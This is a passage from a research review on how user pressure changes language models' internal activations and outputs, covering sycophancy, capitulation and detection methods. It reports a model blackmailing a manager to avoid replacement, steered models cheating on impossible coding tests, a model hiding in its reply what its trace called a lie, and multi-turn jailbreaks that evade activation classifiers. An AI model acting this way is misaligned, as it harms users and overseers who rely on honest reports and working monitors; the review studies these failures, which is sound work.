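An internal change can affect later text even if it leaves the next token the same. Through attention, each layer can use the activations that the same layer received at earlier positions. A difference in layer 20 at one token can therefore leave the next token unchanged but affect a reply several hundred tokens later, when a later position attends to it. The last layer's contribution is an exception because no further layer reads it. An entropy neuron in that layer can influence later text only by changing which token the program picks.

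Sofroniew and colleagues estimated directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. The readings along these directions followed whichever emotion was relevant to the next stretch of text and did not persist. While the model writes about a sad character, the reading for sadness rises, and it may fall again when the story ends. They suggest that a consistent tone across a conversation could come from the model retrieving information from earlier in the conversation each time it needs it. They add that their probes might have missed a more lasting state.

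Even if the model gives the same answer nine times across the eight challenges, the challenges could still affect its tenth answer. If the user next asks how confident the model is, or asks for a summary, the response could use activations from the challenges that the earlier answers did not use. A measurement at a single token, such as the last one of each turn, can also show little strain when there is much more at earlier positions.

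### Correction by later layers

A network that stores features in superposition would benefit from removing interference from its activations, because the interference would grow if every layer passed it on. In theory, a network that also computes with overlapping features needs some form of error correction, which suppresses the interference and lets real features through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for such error correction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (June 2026).

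Small changes to an activation have almost no effect later in the model, but past a certain size their effect rises steeply. Researchers call the flat stretch an activation plateau. The experiment measured how far one has to push an activation in different directions before it leaves the plateau.

1. Take the activation of the last token of a five-token piece of web text, at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B.
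2. Rotate it towards a chosen direction by a small angle, keeping its length the same.
3. Run the rest of the network and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved.
4. Increase the angle until this movement passes a set threshold, using the median over 30 texts.
5. Repeat with mixtures of two directions, and compare the angles.

If the network responds only to the overall size of a change, a mixture of two directions should leave the plateau as soon as either direction alone, after allowing for how sensitive each one is. If the network picks out particular directions, a mixture has to go further, because it is only partly aligned with each. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response to a change *v* as a function of

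Σᵢ *w*ᵢ |*f*ᵢ·*v*|^*p*

where the *f*ᵢ are directions of length one and the *w*ᵢ are their sensitivities. An exponent *p* of 2 means no special treatment. Anything above 2 means that the pure directions have more effect than their mixtures. They fitted *p* for hundreds of pairs.

| Directions | Source of the directions | Mean *p* | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Difference between paired prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
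| Autoencoder | The most active latents of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Optimised | A search for directions with a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random differences | Difference between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | Main directions of variation in ordinary text | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | Chance | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

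The candidate features in the first three rows are above 2, and the controls are close to 2. The random differences are the strictest control because they are constructed like the contrastive directions in every way except meaning. The contrastive result also held in five other models, with different layers and thresholds, and when the measure was the change in output probabilities. When the researchers gradually turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, *p* fell from about 2.4 to 2.

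The effect is real but small. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies that an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as large as a pure direction to leave the plateau. At *p* = 2.3, the median for contrastive directions, the mixture must be 5 per cent larger. Interference usually combines many features. If the formula also held for an even mixture of 50 directions, the mixture would have to be 29 per cent larger, but this goes well beyond what the experiment tested.

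Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent is higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, they measured exponents of 3 to 3.4, which dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned. The exponent also rose as the number of features per neuron increased from 4 to 16. If language models behave similarly, a denser model might suppress more of the interference that its density creates, which would weaken density's effect on the output in the models where one would expect it to be strongest. However, the artificial network is very different from a language model, since its weights are mostly random and only a few settings are tuned, and the researchers themselves attach little importance to the exact values.

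The plateaus could instead arise because ordinary activations occupy only a small part of the available space and the network moves anything slightly outside that part back into it, without any mechanism specific to features. Under either explanation, the later layers reduce small disturbances, so strain that changes the activations only slightly may not show in the output.

This kind of correction should affect some kinds of strain more than others. A direction for "the user disagrees" is probably a feature, so the network should let it pass. It should remove the scattered false readings that the added features cause by overlapping with others. Interference is therefore the kind of strain least likely to show in the output, at least while it remains small. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed one token of a very short text and did not challenge the model, so it is still unclear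 how well the correction works over a long argument.

In the same experiments, the output probabilities were up to about 70 times as sensitive to movement in some directions as in others, which is another reason not to infer the effect of a movement from its size.

### Stock replies and traces that readers cannot recognise

Training often gives a model a standard refusal. Once the model has written "I'm sorry, but I", the next few words are nearly certain, so a wide range of activations leads to the same sentence. The same is true of stock phrases such as "I understand your concern, but my answer remains the same". A reader of the refusals in Fay and colleagues' experiment would have seen no sign of the narrower spread of activations behind them. Some services also replace certain replies with a fixed message from a separate filter, and the text the user sees then hardly depends on the model's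 activations.

A trace can also be in the text without anyone being able to recognise it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. The transfer generally failed if the two models did not start from the same base, so the trace seems to be a statistical pattern that depends on the particular network rather than a message that a careful reader could decode.

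The owl instruction resembles a conversation in that it changed the model's activations through text the model had read, without changing its weights. But the researchers recovered the trace by training another copy of the model on thousands of samples, whereas an observer of the conversation has only nine short replies. The result shows that harmless-looking text can carry information about a model's internal state, but it does not show whether eight challenges leave a trace that anyone could extract.

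### Changed behaviour in calm text

Sofroniew and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an internal change can alter what a model does without altering how it sounds. To find a direction for each of 171 emotion concepts, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each emotion, recorded the activations as the model processed the stories, and averaged them for each emotion. They then subtracted the average over all emotions and removed the main directions of variation in neutral text. They stress that these directions are not evidence that the model feels anything.

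The researchers then gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The reading for "desperate" rose as attempts kept failing and fell once a cheat had passed the tests. To test whether the "desperate" direction affected the behaviour, the researchers added it to the activations or subtracted it, in amounts up to a tenth of the length of a typical activation.

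| Direction | Cheating when subtracted at full strength | Cheating when added at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | about 5 per cent | about 70 per cent |
| Calm | about 65 per cent | about 10 per cent |

In one of these tasks, the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. It cheated in 30 per cent of runs without intervention, and in every run when the researchers added "desperate" at half the full strength. The example they print reads like an ordinary technical explanation, with no clear sign of emotion. The model notices that the test lists follow a regular pattern, explains the formula for such lists and applies it after checking ten entries. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, calls the reasoning "composed and methodical".

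In other cases, the change was visible in the text. When the researchers subtracted "calm" instead, the model wrote in capitals, interrupted itself and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. In another test, an early version of the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learned that it was about to be replaced and that the manager responsible was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. With "desperate" added at half strength, it did so in 72 per cent, and its reasoning became increasingly frantic. Sofroniew and colleagues also note that visible signs generally increased with the strength of the intervention. The example in which the text stayed calm therefore shows that such cases occur, but not how common they are.

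The internal change did reach the output, in the code. A reader looking for agitation would have missed it, but running the function on an irregular list would have revealed it immediately. The equivalent in a conversation under pressure is to check whether the answer is right rather than judge how confident or flustered the model sounds.

The sycophancy results are more relevant to challenges to an answer. In those scenarios, the model receives feedback on an earlier reply and can hold its position or give in. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" representation made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy. If pressure makes this model give in, the internal change responsible may look more like warmth than distress. An observer who looks for signs of anxiety in the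 text or the activations could therefore miss it.

Anthropic warns that training a model to avoid emotional language might teach it to mask the underlying representations instead of removing them. Such masking could widen the gap between activations and text over time. The experiments did not test this concern about future training.

### Does the inside change first?

If strain can build up before it shows, a probe might give warning of a failure. *When Models Break Under Pressure*, an undated summary of a research project, reports exactly this for LLaMA 3.1 8B. The project trained linear probes for four states, which it names after clinical ones:

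- anxiety, meaning greater uncertainty when signals conflict
- avoidance, meaning activity associated with refusal on harmless requests
- helplessness, meaning lower confidence in facts when a user pushes back
- rumination, meaning attention patterns that repeat across positions

The model faced five levels of pressure: a benign prompt, leading questions, disagreement, emotional appeals and openly adversarial prompts. According to the summary, the probe readings jump one level before the model's behaviour fails, and an intervention on the activations confirms that the internal states help cause the failure.

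The claim is closely related to the question of strain and output, but little evidence supports it. The summary gives no failure rates, sample sizes or margins of error, and there appears to be no published paper with the details. With the design as described, the warning could also come early simply because the alarm is set below the reading at which the model fails. Suppose a probe reading climbs through 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 over the five levels, and the model fails once it reaches 0.7. An alarm set at 0.5 will always go off exactly one level before failure. But it will also go off in a conversation where the reading rises to 0.6 and stays there without a failure. The warning's usefulness depends on how often such false alarms occur, which the summary omits.

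The levels differ in kind as well as strength. Disagreement first appears at the third, so the reading from a probe for lower confidence under pushback might jump there only because the user has begun to push back. Lower confidence under pushback is also close to the failure itself, since a model that has lost confidence in a fact under pressure is already partway to dropping it. The reported intervention could show that a state influences behaviour, but even if it worked perfectly, it would not show that the probe detects the state before the behaviour changes, because both can happen in the same reply.

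De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that a proper test has to mark the token where the failure begins, choose the alarm threshold beforehand on separate data, and count how often the first alarm comes before that token. They tried this on a different failure, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of space. They set the threshold so that at most 5 per cent of normal replies in the separate data raised an alarm.

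For Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus, linear probes gave their first alarm before most of the loops, typically 137 to 232 tokens ahead. For Mistral 7B, the alarm mostly came after the loop had started. De Negri and colleagues also tried simple monitors that read only the text or the model's confidence, and these hardly did better than alarms at random moments. So the activations of the model in the project summary can contain a sign of trouble that the text and probabilities do not yet show, but this failure is mechanical and involves no pressure from a user.

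Their results also show why timing has to be measured separately from accuracy. On Apertus, probes at every layer scored above 0.96 at separating failed replies from normal ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the tokens just before the loop as the probe at the worst layer. A rule that only checked whether a reply had reached the maximum length also scored almost perfectly, though it could never give advance warning. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also reports that probes on LLaMA-3.1-8B can read useful safety signals from its activations, but a signal that distinguishes harmful cases from harmless ones does not necessarily appear before the harm.

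*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) describes a parallel case in robotics. Partly blocking the view of a model that controls a robot arm cut its success rate from 57 to 17 per cent. Within the failed attempts, a probe picked out the steps before failure with a score of 0.972 on the same scale, while disagreement between the model's proposed actions scored 0.496, no better than guessing. When the camera shook instead, the same probe scored only 0.689. The comparison covers only failed attempts, so it doesn't measure how often the probe would raise an alarm during a successful one. Like Llama's loops, the case suggests that an internal sign can appear before the failure does. The lower score with the shaking camera suggests that a probe trained on one kind of disturbance may miss coming failures under another.

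### Harmful output with a benign reading inside

The opposite can also happen, when the output changes obviously but a measurement of the model's internal state looks reassuring. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found this in conversations that lead a model step by step to a harmful reply. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it with extra training against jailbreaks, and trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless replies using the models' activations. The classifiers were right more than 99 per cent of the time on single exchanges held out from their training.

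The researchers then took five conversations that had ended in a harmful reply, kept the wording of that reply fixed, and varied only how many of the earlier turns the model was given. As they added turns, the classifiers generally labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, often with a sharp drop as soon as one earlier exchange was included. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the activations moved back towards the harmful examples. Because the reply was identical in every case, the difference must come from the context.

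Bullwinkel and colleagues offer a possible explanation: each turn looks harmless on its own, and the model's representation stays in a benign region up to and including the harmful reply. If so, a probe would find no competition between helping and refusing. But they trained their classifiers on single exchanges, so the classifiers may miss harm that the model represents in another form. A probe that reads calm in a pressured conversation may have the same limitation. The study also covers only five conversations and two versions of one small model.

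Kulkarni's finding that activations move further during attacks than during harmless conversations is compatible with this. An activation can move a long way and still stay on the side that a classifier labels harmless. A monitor that measures movement could disagree with one that classifies activations as harmful or harmless about the same conversation, and the reply would then be the best evidence of what had gone wrong. People can also deliberately make activations look ordinary, so a reply can be harmful even when a monitor classifies the activations as harmless.

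## What pressure leaves in answers, reasoning text, token probabilities and scores

Nearly all the studies of how pressure affects answers, reasoning text, token probabilities and scores measure only output. They can show which signs an observer might find, but not whether strain produced them.

### Changed answers

A changed answer is the easiest sign of pressure to count, but how often answers change depends heavily on what the user typed. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* tested this on eleven commercial models with 240 short moral stories. After a model gave its verdict on a story, the researchers replayed the conversation with and without one line from the user. They measured the line's effect as the difference in how often the verdict changed between the two versions.

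Some lines stated the opposite opinion, while others disputed the verdict without offering another. The table gives the effect, in percentage points, of one line of each kind on four of the models.

| Model | A fairly confident opposing opinion | A hedged dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

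When models were ranked by how readily they gave way, the order was much the same across three stated opinions of differing confidence, and much the same across three polite disputes. But the opinion rankings were almost unrelated to the dispute rankings, with an average correlation of −0.01. A model that withstands eight rounds of "Are you sure?" may therefore give way to a single stated opinion. This suggests that susceptibility to pressure is not one quantity that a single measure of strain could capture.

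The effect of pressure also depends on how settled the answer was at the start. The researchers sampled each model's verdict on each story 21 times. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where at least four verdicts went against the majority than on stories where all 21 agreed. A narrow margin between the two verdicts would produce this pattern. But an opposing opinion had an effect of 17.5 points on Claude Sonnet 5 even on stories where all 21 of its verdicts agreed.

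When the models had to answer yes or no, pressure also shifted them towards "no". The researchers could detect this because they asked both whether the action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, so "no" meant opposite verdicts on the two questions. If a study asked only one of them, a growing preference for the word "no" could look like a change in verdict.

### A right trace and a wrong answer

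Li and colleagues measured how often a correct trace precedes a wrong answer, as in their tonsil example. They mainly used Qwen3-32B, with 700 four-option general-knowledge questions, 700 harder exam questions with up to ten options from MMLU-Pro, and 700 school-level maths problems from GSM8K. The model answered each question once before the eight challenges and again after each one. The researchers shuffled the challenges for each question so that no kind always came late.

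A separate run of Qwen3-32B then labeled each trace with the option its reasoning reached, without access to the question or the correct answer. Combining this label with the model's final answer gives four outcomes.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trace right | The model holds its position | The model gives in although its reasoning did not |
| Trace wrong | The answer is right despite the reasoning | Reasoning and answer both fail |

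Li and colleagues call the top right outcome "unfaithful capitulation". For their main measure, they take each question that the model first answered correctly and later got wrong, and check whether the trace was still correct at the first wrong answer.

| Questions | Reasoning | First wrong answers | Trace still right, per cent (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 67 | 50.7 (39 to 62) |
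| General knowledge | Off | 179 | 12.8 (9 to 19) |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 40 | 50.0 (35 to 65) |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 82 | 14.6 (9 to 24) |
| GSM8K | On | 25 | 32.0 (17 to 52) |

When the researchers removed the options from the general-knowledge questions and let the model answer freely, the rate was 55.1 per cent, so the effect does not depend on choosing a letter. They expected a lower rate for the maths problems because the answer to a maths problem is the last step of the working.

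Li and colleagues compared the same model on the same questions with reasoning on and off, and conclude that reasoning causes the gap between trace and answer. Their counts suggest that the rate is higher with reasoning on mostly because reasoning reduces the number of cases in which both are wrong. On general knowledge, the trace was right in 34 of 67 wrong answers (50.7 per cent) with reasoning on, and in 23 of 179 (12.8 per cent) with it off. On MMLU-Pro, there were 20 such cases with reasoning on and 12 with it off. Reasoning therefore added only about ten cases of a right trace with a wrong answer in each set, but it cut the cases in which both were wrong from 156 to 33 on general knowledge and from 70 to 20 on MMLU-Pro. With reasoning off, any working also appears in the reply beside the answer, which makes the two less likely to disagree.

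To check the labels, GPT-4o read 100 of the traces that the first judge had marked as reaching the right answer before a wrong final answer. It chose the same letter as the first judge for 86, found no clear conclusion in 13, and chose a different letter for one. Both judges read traces cut to 6,000 characters. If the cut removed the end of a long trace, neither judge could have seen a late change in its conclusion.

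The gap appeared in all five sizes of Qwen3 tested, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Those runs used a fixed order of challenges and a different trace judge, and the largest model's rate was 69 per cent with reasoning on, so the exact figure depends on the procedure. The samples outside the Qwen3 family are very small. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with a separate reasoning channel, had a correct reasoning trace at 12 of 14 first wrong answers on general knowledge and 9 of 17 on MMLU-Pro. For Gemma-4-31B-it, which the researchers set up to reason within its reply, the corresponding counts were 4 of 21 and 2 of 9. These results are consistent with the idea that a separate reasoning channel matters, but they cannot establish it.

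A similar pattern appears in longer arguments. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used one AI model to play a mistaken user who produced a new argument at every turn, for up to 25 turns. When a tested model endorsed the false claim, its reasoning trace still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model and subject. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro maintained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal rather than weight, then gave in at turn 12. In its trace, the model described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply.

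A trace can contain the correct position but conclude against it, so containing it is a weaker criterion than concluding it. The two studies' percentages are therefore not directly comparable. The reasoning text for Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models tested, was probably a summary, since Anthropic does not return the raw version.

A reasoning trace is part of the model's output, not its activations. Li and colleagues call the trace's conclusion "latent", but anyone who can see the trace can read that conclusion as easily as the answer. A conflict between the trace and the answer is useful to an observer without access to activations because it appears in the text.

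### The answer slot

To find out where the answer goes wrong, Li and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B at the end of its trace, added the opening words of an answer, and read the probabilities of the option letters at the next position, which they call the answer slot.

| Trace | Original answer | Cases | Mean probability of the right option | Right option most probable, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
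| Right | Right | 200 | 0.96 | 98.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 0.82 | 83.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 197 | 0.05 | 1.5 |

The slot favoured the correct option in 84 per cent of the cases where the model gave a wrong answer after a correct reasoning trace. Li and colleagues suggest that something then overrides the slot, most likely late attention to a wrong letter the user named.

Attention cannot override the slot's probabilities at the same position, because the model computes them after its last layer, when all attention is finished. Only the random draw comes between those probabilities and the letter, so either the draw picked a less probable letter or the model originally produced its letter at a different position from the one tested.

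Sampling could explain much of the pattern in the table. Suppose the right letter has a probability of 0.95 in each of 1,000 replies. At temperature 1, about 50 replies will give a wrong letter, although the right letter is the most probable one in all 50 slots. Selecting those replies and then examining their slots would produce the table's pattern. The 34 general-knowledge cases came from 700 questions with eight challenges each, so a chance of about 1 in 100 of sampling a wrong letter in each reply would be enough to produce them all. At temperature 0.5, a right letter with a probability of 0.95 at temperature 1 would be replaced by a wrong one only about three times in 1,000. Li and colleagues do not give their sampling temperature.

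The added opening could also affect the result. In its original reply, the model may have written an apology or an explanation before the letter, and the letter would then depend on those words. The researchers tried four openings, including one that the model generated itself, and the right option was the most probable in 84 to 91 per cent of cases, so the result is unlikely to come from one particular wording. But unless the opening reproduces everything the model originally wrote before its letter, the test measures probabilities at a different position from the one where the model gave its answer.

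The 197 cases in the last row are a further reason for caution. In these cases the model had originally answered correctly after a wrong trace, but the right option had a probability of only 0.05 in the slot. In both kinds of case, the slot probabilities agreed with the trace and the original answer did not, so these probabilities may show only which letter the trace leads to. Drawing several answers from each trace, and one at temperature zero, would measure how much of the mismatch is due to chance.

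Li and colleagues also tried having the model rewrite its answer to match the trace whenever the two disagreed. On the general-knowledge questions, this corrected 13 per cent of the affected answers and changed 56 per cent from right to wrong. On MMLU-Pro, it corrected 19 per cent and changed 35 per cent from right to wrong. Overall accuracy fell by 2.6 and 1.7 percentage points respectively. The researchers attribute the new errors to traces that contain the user's wrong option as well as the right one. Some may also arise because the method doesn't check whether the trace or the answer is right, so it rewrites right answers that come after wrong traces. The slot test alone included 197 of those. A disagreement between trace and answer is a reason to distrust a reply, but it doesn't show which of the two is right.

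### Probabilities before and after a change

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a study of peer pressure on models, found that models that abandoned a right answer were confident in the wrong one they moved to. Before the pressure, the right answers they later abandoned had an average probability of 0.90, and the wrong answers they moved to had 0.06. Afterwards, the wrong answers had an average probability of 0.92. The final probabilities alone would look like those of a confident model, so detecting the effect of pressure requires comparing the two rounds.

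The initial probabilities were also weak predictors of which answers would change, with a median score of 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. The paper adds that raising or lowering the temperature never altered the new top answer. This is not evidence about how the changes come about, because temperature divides every logit by the same positive number, which cannot change their order.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) instead measures the difference in log-probability between the model's own answer and the one the user suggests. Shifts in probability among the other options do not affect this difference. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also uses a logarithmic scale to compare questions, because probabilities understate the effect of pressure where the model almost never or almost always changes its answer.

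### Gradual decline or sudden failure

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) has the longest conversations and tests whether models keep refusing a harmful request. Each conversation began with one of two fixed requests, either for medical guidance that should come from a professional or for help with building a weapon. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the request. A separate model, Llama Guard 4, marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The conversations ran to depth 101, which counts the turns of both sides and corresponds to 51 replies from the tested model. The table gives the percentage of replies marked safe.

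| Model | Request | First reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapon | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapon | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The figures for the sixth reply are averages over every branch of conversations in which each side gave two alternative responses at every turn. The figures for the 51st reply come from 2,500 single conversations per model and request. In all six rows, safety fell quickly at first and then more slowly. It kept falling even when Llama Guard rated the simulated user's messages as increasingly safe, which suggests that the earlier conversation matters as well as the latest message. Salmani and Lewis caution that a harmless-looking message can still serve the harmful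 aim.

The average refusal rate can fall smoothly even if each conversation switches from refusal to compliance in a single step, so a smooth average does not show that individual conversations weakened gradually. Suppose each conversation that is still refusing has a 3 per cent chance of switching permanently at every reply. The average would fall gradually, with about 22 per cent of conversations still refusing after 50 replies.

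Tang and colleagues give more detail on individual conversations because their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored each reply from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (collapse). They tested 100 questions that assume something false and 100 that assume a stereotype. The table gives the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by turns 5, 10 and 25.

| Model | False facts: turns 5, 10, 25 | Stereotypes: turns 5, 10, 25 |
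|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51, 93, 97 | 41, 54, 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50, 76, 92 | 30, 46, 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42, 62, 74 | 9, 15, 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25, 45, 65 | 0, 10, 20 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up nearly all the facts within ten turns, while GPT-5.6 Terra was still giving some up after twenty. The cumulative percentage of collapsed conversations can only rise, because each conversation ends at its first collapse, so the risk among conversations still running is more informative. On false facts, 27 per cent of GPT-5.6 Terra's remaining conversations collapsed in turns 6 to 10, and 17 per cent in turns 21 to 25. For Claude Sonnet 5, the risk fell from 34 to 7 per cent. A falling risk is the opposite of what one would expect if strain accumulated with every challenge, but it does not rule out accumulation in the remaining conversations, because the easier targets drop out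 early.

Tang and colleagues also found that a fall in a reply's score did not reliably predict a later collapse. DeepSeek's replies about traffic lights were still at full strength at turn 9, three turns before the model gave in. Some failures therefore look sudden to a reader, whatever happens in the activations beforehand.

*Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used shorter conversations with a fixed plan. Its test, MANTA, has 1,088 five-turn conversations about animal welfare. The first turn is an everyday question that affects an animal's welfare without mentioning it, such as which anti-bark collar to buy. The second asks the model for its view, and the last three press it to drop that view. The judge scores how far the model keeps to its view, from 0 to 1. Between the third and fifth turns, the average score fell in all seven models tested, by 0.015 per turn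 for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 0.085 for Mistral Small. These averages again combine conversations that went in different directions, since scores fell by more than 0.1 in total in only 46 per cent of conversations and rose in 13 per cent.

Stronger pressure does not always have a stronger effect. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, the effect did not grow steadily with the user's confidence, and insults moved the models less than polite disputes. The type of argument and how well it fits the last reply seem to matter more than strength. In MANTA, models kept to their views least under social pressure (0.43) and most when the user questioned the evidence (0.60). Tang and colleagues' adaptive user made DeepSeek V4 Pro give in on 50 per cent of the false facts within five turns, compared with 20 per cent for fixed scripts.

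Emotional appeals look especially effective in the same study. The model's position weakened in 44 per cent of the turns that used them and in 20 to 26 per cent of the others. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

Increasing the pressure in steps can also change the task. "Try to answer even if you are unsure" allows a model to say it doesn't know, but "never say that you don't know" forbids it. If invented answers rise suddenly at the second prompt, the model may be following the new instruction rather than reaching a breaking point.

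### Change without pressure

Some of these changes would happen without any pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* placed a verdict in the model's earlier turn and then had the user remark only that they had been looking at the question again. An early training version of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, abandoned the verdict with an average probability of 0.46. That version had not yet been trained as an assistant, so the figure does not apply to commercial chatbots, but it shows why counting changed answers can overstate the effect of pressure. In the fully pretrained base model, the probability of a change was 0.54 higher after an opposing opinion than after the neutral remark.

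A wrong answer can also influence a model regardless of who gives it. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, a wrong answer that appeared once with no source moved the models more often than one attributed to a named speaker (91.6 against 51.3 per cent). A model could behave this way by copying text from its context, without responding to social pressure. Calm conversations should therefore mention the same wrong answers as the pressured ones.

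Ordinary conversations can lower performance too. Luong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Laban and others, which reported a 39 per cent drop in conversations of several turns compared with single messages. Users in that study revealed the requirements of a task piece by piece, without arguing with the model, and models tended to commit to a guess before they had all the information. The drop therefore reflects missing information as well as length, but it shows that answers can get worse late in a conversation without pressure.

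Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of conversation length from the effects of repetition and the model's earlier concessions. A matched control could use 50 harmless exchanges on a related subject, followed by the original request. If the model still refused as reliably as at the start, length would probably not explain the decline.

### What a score leaves out

A pass or fail mark can miss a large concession. In a study by Tang and colleagues, a simulated user claimed that people from a certain country are generally thieves, and one model replied that the user need not believe this but should act as if it were true. The judge gave the reply 1 out of 4. Because only 0 counts as a collapse, the conversation continued as if the model had held its position. The researchers therefore recorded discriminatory advice separately.

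Small judging errors also add up when one recorded collapse fails a whole conversation. A judge that wrongly recorded a collapse in 1 per cent of turns would fail 21 per cent of 24-turn conversations in which the model never gave in. That is about the rate reported for GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes. The researchers defined collapse strictly, so the judge's true error rate may well be lower. Their check, in which one person agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 replies, is too small to establish a rate below 1 per cent.

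A finer scale does not solve the problem if people disagree about how to use it. In MANTA, three expert reviewers scored 40 conversations, and their scores for the pressured turns correlated at only 0.21 on average. One reviewer was consistently harsher than the others. The automated judge scored replies an average of 0.27 higher than the reviewers did, apparently because it treated hedged statements as firmer. That gap is larger than Mistral Small's whole decline from the third to the fifth turn, which was about 0.17. A constant offset would cancel out when turns are compared, but a judge that is lenient towards hedging will miss the early weakening that someone looking for strain would most want to see.

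The reviewers scored only the conversations with Claude Opus 4.7, which GPT-5.4 judged. A Claude model judged the other six models, so that no model judged its own family. Part of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the rest could therefore come from the change of judge. Salmani and Lewis used the same classifier throughout, which makes their turns easier to compare, but they did not check its labels against human labels.

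### What models say about their own state

In transcripts that users post on forums, a chatbot in a long argument sometimes writes that it notices resistance, or that the conversation is pulling it off course, and then continues in the same direction. Some users take this as a sign of conflict inside the model.

A model's comments about its own resistance or shifting position are weak evidence of strain. A conversation about pressure makes words such as "resistance" likely regardless of what is happening in the activations. The model can also reread its earlier replies and infer that its position has moved, as any reader could. A comment can therefore be accurate even if the model has no access to its own activations.

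A better test is to change the activations in a way that cannot be inferred from the text, and then ask the model about it. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did this in 2025 by adding the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In the most successful setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials, and it almost never reported one when nothing had been added. Some self-reports can therefore depend on activations. But the model missed most of the changes even though the question told it what to look for, and the experiment used artificial changes without conversational pressure. The absence of a comment is no more reliable as evidence about activations, since steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" could make it cheat while its text remained calm.

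To apply Lindsey's method to conversational pressure, a researcher could find the direction that separates activations in pressured conversations from those in matched calm ones, add it to the activations during a calm conversation, and ask the model whether anything had changed. Adding a control direction of the same size would show whether the model was reacting only to the disturbance. If the model reported pressure more often with the first direction than with the control, those reports could not come from rereading an argument, because the calm conversation would not contain one.

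## Detecting strain without access to activations

An observer who cannot read activations can detect strain only through its effects on the output. In the opening case, that observer has nine replies with the same answer and can pay for more. Researchers have developed several methods that could help the observer learn more from outputs, but they designed most of them to catch factual errors. A good record at that task is only indirect evidence that a method can detect strain.

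| Method | What the observer needs | Extra cost per reply checked |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of the chosen token and preferably its rivals | None |
| Repeated samples | Text, and a temperature above zero | About ten replies, plus comparisons of their meaning |
| Reworded questions | Text | One reply per wording |
| Trace against answer | The raw reasoning trace | One call to a judge model |
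| Path of the conversation | The text of every turn | A short run of a text encoder per message |
| Stand-in model | Text, and an open model to read it | One pass through the open model |
| Time per token | Precise timings | None |

### Token probabilities at the answer

In the earlier example with two answers, A's lead over B falls from 4 to 1, and A's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.73. An observer who can see both probabilities can calculate the lead as ln(*p*_A / *p*_B) and compare it with the lead after a calm turn. This is the most direct method, but most leading commercial models do not return the probabilities.

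A longer answer has no single token to read, so researchers often average over all its tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured confidence in an answer of *n* tokens as

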